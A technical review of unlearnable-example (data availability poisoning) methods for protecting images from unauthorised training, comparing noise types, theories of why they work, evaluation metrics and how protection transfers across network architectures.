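# Whether unlearnable-example protections survive changes of architecture, task and training recipe

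## What unlearnable examples are and how protection is measured

An unlearnable example is a training image or video that keeps its original label but carries added noise too faint for a person to notice. The noise makes a model trained on such examples perform badly on ordinary data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and proposed the technique as a way for people to share photographs online without giving scrapers usable training data. Other papers use the terms "availability attacks" or "indiscriminate poisoning" to mean much the same thing.

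Unlearnable examples are training data altered to lower the overall performance of models trained on them. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the altered data must do much worse on clean data, and the change must be invisible to people. Adversarial attacks, by contrast, alter the input to a finished model so that the model errs. Backdoor attacks also alter training data, but they plant a trigger and leave the model accurate whenever the trigger is absent. Machine unlearning removes the influence of some data from a model after training.

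### The protector and the trainer

An artist (the protector) might add noise to each image before posting it on a public site. Someone else (the trainer) might then scrape the images and train a model on them without permission. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) sets out a version of this scenario in which the trainer has every protected image and its label, but neither the originals nor the noise on its own.

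Huang and colleagues assume that the protector has full access to their own images but cannot interfere with training or see the rest of the training set. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, add that the protector does not know the trainer's architecture, starting weights or training routine. The noise therefore has to work on a model the protector never sees.

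Most experiments nevertheless protect the entire training set, which no individual user could do. Fowl and colleagues describe how a social media company could alter all its users' pictures before displaying them, so that a scraped copy of the site would be useless for training.

### What the protector wants to solve

The protector's aim has two levels. At the lower level the trainer fits a model to the noisy images. At the upper level the protector chooses the noise so that this fitted model does as badly as possible on clean test images:

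$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[L(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $\delta_i$ its noise, and $f$ a network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the network's prediction moves away from the label. The noise budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any pixel. The cap is usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range, which researchers in this field commonly treat as invisible.

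Nobody solves this problem directly for deep networks, because the weights $\theta^*$ result from a whole training run, and improving the noise by even one step would require tracing its effect back through every update. Some early methods approximated the two levels by alternating between them. The methods that now serve as standard comparisons solve an easier problem that leaves out the clean test loss. Only experiments can show whether these methods raise that loss, and each kind of model a trainer might use has to be tested separately.

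### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues chose a replacement that looks backwards at first sight. Their error-minimising noise (EM) makes each training image as easy as possible to fit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f'(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The network $f'$ is a surrogate for the trainer's model, which the protector doesn't know. Intuitively, a network learns by correcting its errors, so it learns little from an image on which its error is already close to zero. The noise works as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but is missing from ordinary data. The procedure below makes separate noise for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

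1. Take an untrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, as the surrogate.
2. Train it for 10 steps on images with the current noise added.
3. Hold its weights fixed and improve the noise on every image in 20 small steps. Each step computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, then moves every value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss. Any value that has left the budget goes back to its edge.
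4. Check the surrogate's error on the noisy training set. If it is still above 1%, return to step 2.

The third step uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for making adversarial examples, but to reduce the loss instead of increasing it. With a budget of 8, each PGD step moves a value by 0.8, so 20 steps are just enough to move it from one end of the allowed range to the other.

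Huang and colleagues train the surrogate only briefly between rounds of noise optimisation, presumably because a surrogate that had already learned the pictures would have little loss left for the noise to reduce. The whole procedure takes about 60% as much computation as an ordinary training run. They call it bi-level optimisation, but both levels minimise the same loss. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it a min-min problem, solved by alternating between the two minimisations.

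### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl and colleagues went the other way. Their method, which later papers call targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), first trains a surrogate on clean images and then freezes it. It uses 250 PGD steps per image to find noise that raises the frozen model's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(f'(x_i+\delta_i;\theta_{\text{clean}}),y_i)$$

A class-targeted variant picks a wrong class for each true one and lowers the loss for the wrong class instead. The surrogate then classifies a picture of a hen as an ostrich, though its label is still "hen". A new model trained on such pictures learns to associate ostrich-like features with the label "hen", so it may fail to recognize unaltered pictures of hens.

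On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, while EM cut it to 19.85% in the same comparison. Huang and colleagues had also tried loss-maximising noise on individual images, with 20 steps, and found that the network learned anyway, so the untargeted version's extra steps seem to matter. Targeting matters more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Untargeted noise reduced accuracy there from 66.56% to 36.63%, and class-targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes most images towards a handful of classes and so carries little usable signal.

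TAP also suits a platform better than EM does, because once the platform has the frozen model, it can add noise to each upload as it arrives. EM updates the model and the noise together over a full dataset.

### Noise without a surrogate

Some noise can be made without a model. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds linearly separable perturbations (LSP) from random numbers. The method assigns each class one corner of a high-dimensional cube and scatters points around that corner, one for every image in the class. It then expands each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch, lays the patches out in a grid, crops the grid to the size of the image and scales down its values until the noise is faint. On the hardware used in the paper, generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took under 3 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for EM or TAP. A ResNet-18 trained on the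 perturbed images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) presents the autoregressive method (AR), which generates the noise pixel by pixel. It starts from two random rows and columns and slides a 3-by-3 window across the image, computing each new value as a weighted sum of the other eight in the window. The weights are fixed for each class and colour channel, but the starting values differ between images, so each image in a class gets a different pattern generated by the same rule.

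AR and LSP limit the overall size of the noise rather than the largest change to any pixel. On CIFAR-10, the limit works out to a typical change of about 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale for AR and about 6 for LSP, though individual pixels can change more. Comparisons with EM and TAP are therefore not always like for like.

### One pattern per class or one per image

Class-wise noise adds the same pattern to every image with a given label, while sample-wise noise adds a different pattern to each image. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random sample-wise noise still reaches about 90% accuracy, because the noise is unrelated to the labels. Even random noise lowers accuracy to about 10% when it is applied class-wise.

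EM has class-wise and sample-wise forms. For the class-wise form, Huang and colleagues accumulate the changes from all images in a class into a single pattern, using a fifth of the training images and about a tenth of the computation of an ordinary training run. This form protects slightly better, with clean test accuracy of 16.42% against 19.93% for the sample-wise form, and the protector can apply the pattern to new images immediately.

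The weakness of class-wise noise is that a trainer can recover it. Averaging the images of a class blurs away the pictures and leaves the shared pattern. Subtracting a single leaked original from its protected copy also gives the noise for the whole class. Sample-wise noise prevents both attacks, which is why much of the later work prefers it.

### Reading clean test accuracy

The standard test trains a fresh model on protected images and measures its accuracy on clean ones. This clean test accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same model trained on clean data instead and with the accuracy of random guessing.

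CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing gets 10%. Suppose a network scores 94% after training on clean images. If it also scores 94% after training on protected images, the noise has had no effect. If it scores 60%, the trainer has lost 34 points, but the model is still right six times as often as guessing. The noise has removed only about 40% of the accuracy above guessing, and a determined trainer might well keep the model. At 12%, the model is barely better than guessing and almost useless.

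Published results fall at all these levels. Liu, Chen and Zhang report 12.77% for their own noise, against 92.11% on clean data. Li, Xu and colleagues measured 61.82% for EM when the trainer began with a pretrained network, compared with only 84.10% on clean data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they found that EM had almost no effect on the same network, which reached 55.53% with EM and 55.73% on clean data. Without the clean figure, 55.53% could be mistaken for partial protection.

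Researchers disagree on how to rate scores below chance (10%). Fowl and colleagues count 6.25% as better than 10%, while Liu, Chen and Zhang score methods by their closeness to 10% and remark that the field has no unified criterion. The second view is defensible, since a model that reliably does worse than guessing must have learned something about the classes.

A network with low clean test accuracy is of little use as trained, but it may still have learned something from the protected images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* by taking networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 images and retraining only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. The TAP network's accuracy rose to 69.99%, while a network with random weights reached 35.97% after the same retraining, so the TAP network had learned a good deal from the protected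 images. The sample-wise EM network reached only 39.56%.

When only part of the data carries noise, a model trained on all of it has to be compared with one trained on the clean part alone. Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10, and a model trained on the full set scored 86.85%. The clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the 40,000 protected images added only about two and a half points. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) uses the same measure, in which a smaller gap between the two models means the trainer gained less from the protected part. Protected images can also lower accuracy. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on half of the clean data scored 91.16%, but mixing in protected images reduced this to 69.68%.

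Protection for a single person in a large dataset should be measured by the model's accuracy on that person, not its overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, and the trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

### Why the protector moves first

All these measurements test one protector against one trainer at one moment. In practice, the protector acts first and the trainer can respond later, when the owner can no longer change the noise in a scraped copy. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that the noise must therefore work against every future model, including any built with access to the protection tool. They studied Fawkes, a tool that alters face photographs on a similar principle and had over 500,000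 downloads. Fawkes was released in July 2020 and proved ineffective against a face recognition model published in March 2021, so a trainer could defeat it by keeping old scraped photographs until the newer model was available.

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, model the exchange as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower picks the best reply. They prove that a best strategy for the protector exists, given a fixed family of networks and a fixed training loss. A real trainer is under no obligation to stay within either. EM noise made by the recipe above assumes a ResNet-18 with random starting weights that learns to classify labelled images, and the trainer can depart from that in several ways:

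- use another architecture;
- start from pretrained weights, and perhaps freeze some layers, which *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes as the typical practice of unauthorised trainers;
- change the learning objective, for instance by learning without labels or by adversarial training, which alters the images at each step to make them as hard as possible for the current model;
- train for another task, or for several at once, the case that Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, take up;
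- change the optimisation, if only by stopping early: Huang and colleagues found that class-wise random noise fails against a trainer who stops at around the fifteenth pass through the data;
- change the data, by distorting or compressing the images or by adding clean ones.

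## Why the noise stops a model from learning

Researchers disagree about why networks learn so little from protected images. This matters in practice because each explanation implies which changes by the trainer would defeat the noise. For example, if the noise is an easily learned pattern tied to the labels, it should hinder learning in any architecture that can find the pattern, but have little effect if the trainer uses different labels.

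### Noise as a shortcut

The best-known explanation comes from Yu and colleagues, who devised LSP. They took the noise made by several earlier methods, labelled each piece with its image's class, and trained simple classifiers on the noise alone. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, fitted EM noise and class-targeted TAP noise with 100% accuracy, and untargeted TAP noise with 91.5%. On the clean images, its accuracy was 49.9%. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of pixel values can separate nearly all of it by class.

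Neither EM nor TAP is designed to produce separable noise. The surrogates used ReLU, an activation function that makes a network piecewise linear, so Yu and colleagues repeated the test with tanh, a smooth function. The noise was still almost separable.

Separable noise is thus an easy shortcut. Yu and colleagues used LSP to test whether separability is enough by itself, and it protects about as well as optimised noise. The noise also has to survive the routine changes made to images during training. When they left out the step that expands each number into an 8-by-8 patch, the noise remained separable, but networks trained with ordinary random cropping and flipping kept a high clean test accuracy. Presumably a shift of a few pixels leaves a patch looking much the same but disrupts a pattern that changes at every pixel.

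This explanation gives a reason to expect transfer between architectures, since any common network can represent a linear rule. Liu and colleagues therefore used a linear classifier as the surrogate for generating their noise. The noise has to encode the class label in a form the linear classifier can use, while leaving the classifier uncertain about the rest of the picture. Five deep networks trained on the protected images scored between 12.77% and 20.32% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues also report that deep networks trained on protected data behave more like linear models, whichever of the existing methods made the noise, and propose this "linearisation" as the underlying mechanism.

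### Effective noise that is not separable

Noise can protect images without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in AR, which computes each pixel of noise from its neighbours. A linear model fitted AR noise with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean images, so the noise is harder to separate than the photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on AR images scored only 13.77% on clean ones.

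AR noise is still simple in a looser sense, because a small two-layer convolutional network can sort it by class. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, which suits noise made with a 3-by-3 window, but other kinds of network may not detect it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained a three-layer network without such filters on AR images. It reached 62.02% accuracy on clean test images, against 62.12% after training on clean images. Whether the protection transfers to a new network therefore depends on whether that network can learn the shortcut.

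The trainer's network receives the noise mixed with pictures, not alone. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to whole protected images, it still reached 100% accuracy on sample-wise EM but only 62.40% on TAP, not far above the 53.94% for clean images. Yet TAP protected images better than sample-wise EM in their standard test.

Zhu and colleagues also object that if the noise were just a linear shortcut, it should badly hurt a linear model. In their experiments, EM noise reduced a linear model's clean test accuracy from 39.13% to 32.09%, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a model can fit a shortcut and still give some weight to the rest of the picture. How much that weight helps accuracy depends on what else is in the picture.

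### A worked example

Suppose each training example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a signal input equal to $y$, and 100 nuisance inputs. The nuisance inputs represent everything in a photograph that is unrelated to its class, such as background and lighting. They are independent of the label and of each other, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. The signal has weight $w$, and the nuisance weights are fixed at a size of 0.1.

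Together the nuisance inputs add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$ to the score. On clean data the score is $wy$ plus this noise, so the model is right with probability

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi(w),$$

where $\Phi(w)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $w$.

Let training start at $w=0$ and end once the score averages 3 in the correct direction. On clean data $w$ has to reach 3, which gives an accuracy of 99.9%. Now the protector adds a shortcut input, equal to $7.7y$ in the training data and 0 in clean data. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its input, so the shortcut's weight grows 7.7 times as fast as $w$, and the shortcut contributes $7.7^2\approx 59$ times as much to the score. Training ends when $w$ is only 0.05. Clean accuracy is then 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. (A faint pattern can be this strong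 in a real image because it is spread over thousands of pixels.)

The model has still learned the signal, since $w$ is positive. Without the nuisance inputs, any positive $w$ would classify clean data correctly. The shortcut lowers accuracy by ending training before the signal can outweigh those inputs. Some protected networks may likewise learn useful features but give them too little weight, which would explain how Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could recover accuracy by retraining only the last layer on clean images.

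A model that starts at $w=3$ keeps its accuracy because its loss is already low and any remaining gradient pushes $w$ up. By the same reasoning, the protection may fail against pretrained networks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that feature extractors trained on clean data do resist shortcuts better.

The example can also model TAP if we set the signal input to $-y$ during training, because TAP's noise carries features of a wrong class. Gradient descent then makes $w$ negative, and clean accuracy falls below chance, as it does for some networks trained on TAP images.

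In the example, the model relies on the shortcut because the shortcut's input is larger. Proving that something similar happens in a nonlinear model is harder. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a case where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, which no linear model can learn. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observed that when real networks train on data with AR noise, clean test accuracy peaks early and then falls to chance. In the example, accuracy never falls if the nuisance weights are fixed.

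### Lower mutual information between features

Zhu and colleagues look for the cause in the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before its last layer assigns a class. They take a network trained on protected images and compare its features for a clean picture, $Z$, with those for the protected copy, $Z'$. The comparison uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another:

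$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

It is zero when the two are independent. The main theoretical result bounds the network's expected error on clean data, $R_{\text{clean}}$, in terms of its error on protected data, $R_{\text{prot}}$:

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{prot}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d(Z,Z')$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, which the noise does not change, and $d$ measures how differently the two sets of features are distributed. Lower mutual information raises the upper bound on clean error but does not force the error to reach it, so the theorem allows protection to work but does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that clean features follow a normal distribution within each class and that the noise shifts them by a normally distributed amount.

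The experiments are stronger evidence. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto random directions, estimate it along each and average the results. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.712 after clean training and 0.675 with random noise, which barely affected accuracy. EM lowered it to 0.640, TAP to 0.587 and AR to 0.562. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between lost accuracy and lost mutual information was 0.78. The rank correlation between lost accuracy and linear separability was 0.03 when separability was measured on the noise and 0.28 when it was measured on the protected images.

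That comparison makes mutual information look somewhat better than it should, because only the 0.78 correlation includes random noise. The published figures give 0.70 on the same nine methods. Without MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information, the correlation falls to 0.57. With only eight methods, a correlation of that size could well be due to chance.

Lowering mutual information directly gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to the procedure that makes EM noise. Mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and clean test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. MI-UE goes further by pulling the features of images in the same class together, which a second theorem links to lower mutual information. It reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 9.95%, the level of guessing.

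On this account, the noise should protect data better against deeper networks. A linear model has no feature extractor, so its features are the pixels, which faint noise can change only slightly. Deeper networks can amplify the change. The measurements are consistent with this, though the effect is small among modern networks. EM noise lowered accuracy by 70.28 points for a ResNet-18 and by 72.23 points for a 152-layer ResNet.

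The drop in mutual information does not fully explain why EM noise reduces accuracy. The noise lowered accuracy by half a point under adversarial training and by 70 points under ordinary training, yet mutual information fell by about the same amount in both cases (0.073 and 0.072). Zhu and colleagues note that random noise also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training, by 0.052, so the part of the drop specific to EM is smaller. Even so, a protector cannot take a drop in mutual information under one training recipe as a sign that the noise will work under another.

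### A flatter loss

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) explains protection through the loss landscape, the surface that shows how the training loss changes as the weights change. Training follows the slope downhill. Where the surface is almost flat, a step changes the loss very little, and Ye, Su and Qian argue that the model then learns very little.

Their Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL) measures the steepness around the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer at pass $t$ through the data:

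$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l,\rho,t)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\left|L(\theta_l+v;D_{\text{tr}})-L(\theta_l;D_{\text{tr}})\right|$$

With all other layers frozen, a 10-step search looks for the perturbation $v$ to the layer's weights, of length at most $\rho=0.05$, that changes the training loss most. A high value means the layer's weights still matter to the loss. $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the model's training data, which for a protected model is the protected data.

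Unlearnable Distance (UD) turns these values into a score for a dataset. First, a clustering algorithm splits the SAL values from each pass of clean training into a high and a low group. The average of the two group centres over all $T_c$ passes is the threshold $\beta$:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}\big(\kappa_1(t)+\kappa_2(t)\big)$$

Parameters with a SAL above $\beta$ count as learnable. If $n_p(t)$ and $n_c(t)$ are the numbers of learnable parameters in the protected and clean models at pass $t$, and the protected model trains for $T_p$ passes, then

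$$\mathrm{UD}=\frac{\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} n_p(t)}{\frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} n_c(t)}$$

A score near 0 is meant to indicate that the data are close to unlearnable, and a score of 1 that the protected model has as many learnable parameters as the clean one. Ye and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on test accuracy, partly because they had found that protected images remained useful on Taskonomy, a dataset for training several tasks at once. Different tasks have different losses, so weights in a flat region of one task's loss may be in a sloped region of another's. This is a reason to expect the protection to weaken when the task changes.

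The main benchmark uses a ResNet-18. It includes DeepConfuse, an early method that trains a network to generate the noise, and one-pixel shortcut (OPS), which changes the same single pixel in every image of a class.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | UD | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | UD | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | UD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.11 | – | 75.23 | – | 69.13 | – |
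| EM | 26.52 | 0.187 | 12.34 | 0.111 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| REM | 30.26 | 0.464 | 20.32 | 1.000 | 4.90 | 1.280 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51 | 0.301 | 54.66 | 0.996 | 5.00 | 1.828 |
| TAP | 29.85 | 1.639 | 33.75 | 1.213 | 1.20 | 2.269 |
| LSP | 10.23 | 0.343 | 2.15 | 0.373 | 4.40 | 1.796 |
| OPS | 11.98 | 0.157 | 10.09 | 0.009 | 3.30 | 1.430 |

UD often does not track accuracy. On CIFAR-10, EM and TAP leave the model with similar accuracy, but TAP's UD is almost nine times as high. On CIFAR-100, REM and DeepConfuse have nearly the same UD, although their accuracies differ by 34 points. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, every method except EM has a UD above 1 while accuracy is 5% or less.

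Ye and colleagues conclude that TAP is a conventional poisoning attack and not a source of true unlearnable examples, because models trained on its examples still learn, but learn the wrong things. The distinction is reasonable, but a protector who wants the trainer's model to fail has no obvious reason to care about it.

### Testing Unlearnable Distance

The scores for other architectures raise a more basic problem. Ye and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with two more convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The published EM scores divide each network's count of learnable parameters by the same network's count after clean training, as the definition requires. The published TAP and OPS scores instead divide every count by the ResNet-18's clean figure of 3.32. Correcting the divisor changes them considerably:

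| Network | Learnable parameters, clean training | EM | TAP, published | TAP, corrected | OPS, published | OPS, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 3.32 | 0.187 | 1.639 | 1.64 | 0.157 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.364 | 1.256 | 6.04 | 0.340 | 1.64 |
| SENet-18 | 3.21 | 0.302 | 1.614 | 1.67 | 0.248 | 0.26 |
| ViT | 1.15 | 1.573 | 0.584 | 1.69 | 0.818 | 2.36 |

Ye and colleagues report that TAP's UD falls as networks become more complex. With the right divisor, that trend disappears.

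They also infer from EM's UD of 1.573 on the ViT that stronger models are harder to protect against. Clean test accuracy does not support this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.39% for a ViT trained on EM images, and Zhu and colleagues measured 27.35%, both close to their results for a ResNet-18. Larger ViTs did slightly worse than smaller ones. Noise can evidently ruin a network's accuracy even when its UD is well above 1.

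If UD is a useful measure, it should also rise when a countermeasure lets a model learn from the data again. The next table compares the UD scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the clean test accuracies that Zhu and colleagues measured for EM under the same kinds of countermeasure. UEraser trains on the augmented versions of each image that the model finds hardest, MixUp blends pairs of images, and CutOut blanks out part of each image.

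| Countermeasure | UD, clean data | UD, TAP | UD, EM | Accuracy with EM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1.639 | 0.187 | 24.17 |
| JPEG compression | 0.747 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 82.78 |
| Adversarial training | 2.151 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 84.57 |
| UEraser | 1.301 | 0.243 | 0.127 | 91.41 |
| MixUp | 1.097 | 0.579 | 0.386 | 27.22 |
| CutOut | 1.120 | 0.605 | 0.470 | 22.90 |

For EM, the measure fails this check. CutOut raises UD the most but does not improve accuracy. Adversarial training and UEraser restore most of the lost accuracy but lower UD, which would suggest that they made the data harder to learn. Normalizing against a clean model trained with the same countermeasure lowers these two scores further, to 0.06 and 0.10. For OPS, adversarial training raises UD only from 0.157 to 0.169.

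UD seems to measure how much the training loss still responds to the weights, averaged over the run. That gives some indication of whether training is still active, but not of what the model has learned. In the worked example, the training loss depends on the total score, not on whether that score comes from the signal or the shortcut. A fixed nudge of 0.05 also disturbs a layer with small weights more than one with large weights, which makes UD scores from different architectures hard to compare.

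UD may still reflect how reusable a network's features are, which accuracy misses. TAP has the highest UD of the methods tested on CIFAR-10, and TAP networks also gained most when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer on clean images. The same retraining took a ViT trained on EM images to 49.57%, about 12 points above a ViT with random weights, while a ResNet-18 trained on EM images ended less than 4 points above one with random weights. So the ViT with the surprisingly high UD had learned more reusable features, even though its accuracy before retraining was just as poor. The match between UD and feature quality is loose, since OPS has the lowest UD on CIFAR-10 but yields better features than EM, REM or LSP.

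In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this kind of protection shallow because a model can do badly at its final weights even when much better weights are close by. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise EM noise on one class, and it did poorly on clean images of that class. They then tested how much accuracy a small, guided change to the weights could restore, both in this model and in versions from which they had tried to erase the protected class. They conclude that protection needs to be tested across nearby weights as well as at the final ones.

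## Changing the architecture

The simplest way to test whether a shortcut also misleads other networks is to change only the architecture. The new network still starts from random weights and learns to sort the images into the same classes.

### What the noise takes from the surrogate

The procedure for making EM noise ends once the surrogate makes almost no errors on the noisy images. The protector therefore knows how the surrogate responds to these images, but another network may respond differently. TAP noise has a further link to its surrogate, because it carries the features that the surrogate associates with a wrong class.

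Other properties of the noise are regularities in the data that any network might learn, such as a pattern repeated across a whole class or the near-linear separability of EM noise. Liu, Chen and Zhang used a linear surrogate to protect images from five deep networks, so the surrogate does not have to resemble the trainer's model.

How much the surrogate has been trained can matter more than its architecture. In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared nine protections under common training settings. One, HYPO, lowers the loss on each image much as EM does, but uses a surrogate that is already trained. With a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and target, a network trained on images with EM noise reached 20.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while one trained on images with HYPO noise reached 70.38%.

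Surrogate mismatch is the protection lost because the protector designed the noise on a different network from the trainer's. A second effect can look the same from outside, since some networks may resist a method even when the protector designs the noise for them. Let $A(s,t)$ be the clean test accuracy of a target network $t$ trained on noise from surrogate $s$. The rise in accuracy when the trainer switches from $s$ to $t$ then splits into two parts:

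$$A(s,t)-A(s,s)=\underbrace{\big[A(s,t)-A(t,t)\big]}_{\text{mismatch}}+\underbrace{\big[A(t,t)-A(s,s)\big]}_{\text{resistance of the target}}$$

Transfer tables usually give only the left-hand side. To separate the two parts, someone has to make the noise again on each target.

### Transfer between convolutional networks

Huang and colleagues tested transfer when they introduced EM in 2021. They made the noise on a ResNet-18 and trained three other convolutional networks on images containing it. With sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 scored 18.89% and a DenseNet-121 scored 20.25%, about the same as the ResNet-18's 19.93%. VGG-11, an older design without connections that skip layers, reached 29.00%. The gap was much wider on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where VGG-11 scored 35.91% and the ResNet-18 scored 8.22%.

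Class-wise noise removed nearly all of the gap on CIFAR-10 (16.93% against 16.42%) and about half of it on SVHN. Any of these networks can presumably learn a repeated pattern easily, whereas noise fitted to individual images depends more on the surrogate's gradients. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation less well, because VGG-11 ended about three points above the ResNet-18 with either form of noise.

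The face recognition experiment described earlier, in which the protection worked well, also involved a change of architecture. Huang and colleagues made the noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from a separate dataset, while the trainer used an Inception-ResNet.

In March 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues published a comparison of unlearnable-example methods on the same four networks, all trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It includes GUE, the game-theoretic method of Liu, Wang and Gao, and Transferable UE, which is meant to work for both supervised and unsupervised training. It also includes 14A, a noise generator built with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The team designed its own method, BAIT, mainly for pretrained networks.

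| Method | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-11 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EM | 16.42 | 13.45 | 14.71 | 16.93 |
| REM | 15.18 | 25.57 | 41.54 | 47.68 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 15.94 | 17.47 | 17.15 |
| Transferable UE | 10.67 | 12.23 | 17.60 | 12.79 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 12.97 | 13.71 | 23.89 |
| 14A | 41.34 | 24.85 | 48.97 | 39.87 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 10.01 | 10.05 | 10.13 |

The EM row matches the class-wise results of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal, so it repeats the 2021 experiment and is not new evidence.

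### Conflicting results for REM

With REM, accuracy rises from 15.18% on the ResNet-18 to 47.68% on VGG-11. This is a failure of transfer only if the noise came from a ResNet-18, and neither the main text nor the appendix names the surrogate for this table. In their main experiment with pretrained networks, Li, Xu and colleagues made and tested the noise on the same network. If they did so here, REM works badly on VGG-11 even when the noise is made on that network.

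The surrogate is more likely a ResNet-18. The EM figures come from ResNet-18 noise, and two of the GUE figures (12.97% and 13.71%) reappear in *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the full-spectrum method mentioned earlier that spreads its noise over both coarse and fine detail. There, the figures come from a transfer test with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The two papers also share several authors.

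Qin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate to make EM and REM noise, then tested the noise on four other convolutional networks. They also tested LSP and AR on them, which need no surrogate. The four networks included MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, and SENet-18, which adds a mechanism that reweights channels.

| Method | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | SENet-18 (%) | MobileNetV2 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
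|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EM | 20.78 | 14.41 | 13.60 | 15.62 | 13.89 |
| REM | 17.47 | 16.26 | 20.99 | 20.83 | 21.45 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 19.23 | 18.54 | 16.82 | 18.94 |
| AR | 11.74 | 11.83 | 13.68 | 13.36 | 13.43 |

REM transfers well in APBench. DenseNet-121 scored 21.45%, roughly half its figure in the 2026 comparison, and ResNet-50 scored about nine points lower than it did there. The two groups may have got different results because of how they ran REM, which trains its surrogate adversarially. The strength of that training (4/255 in APBench) affects the noise. APBench did not test VGG-11, the network with the worst result in the 2026 comparison, so that result has no direct check. Until someone repeats it with a stated surrogate, it is weak evidence that REM fails to transfer.

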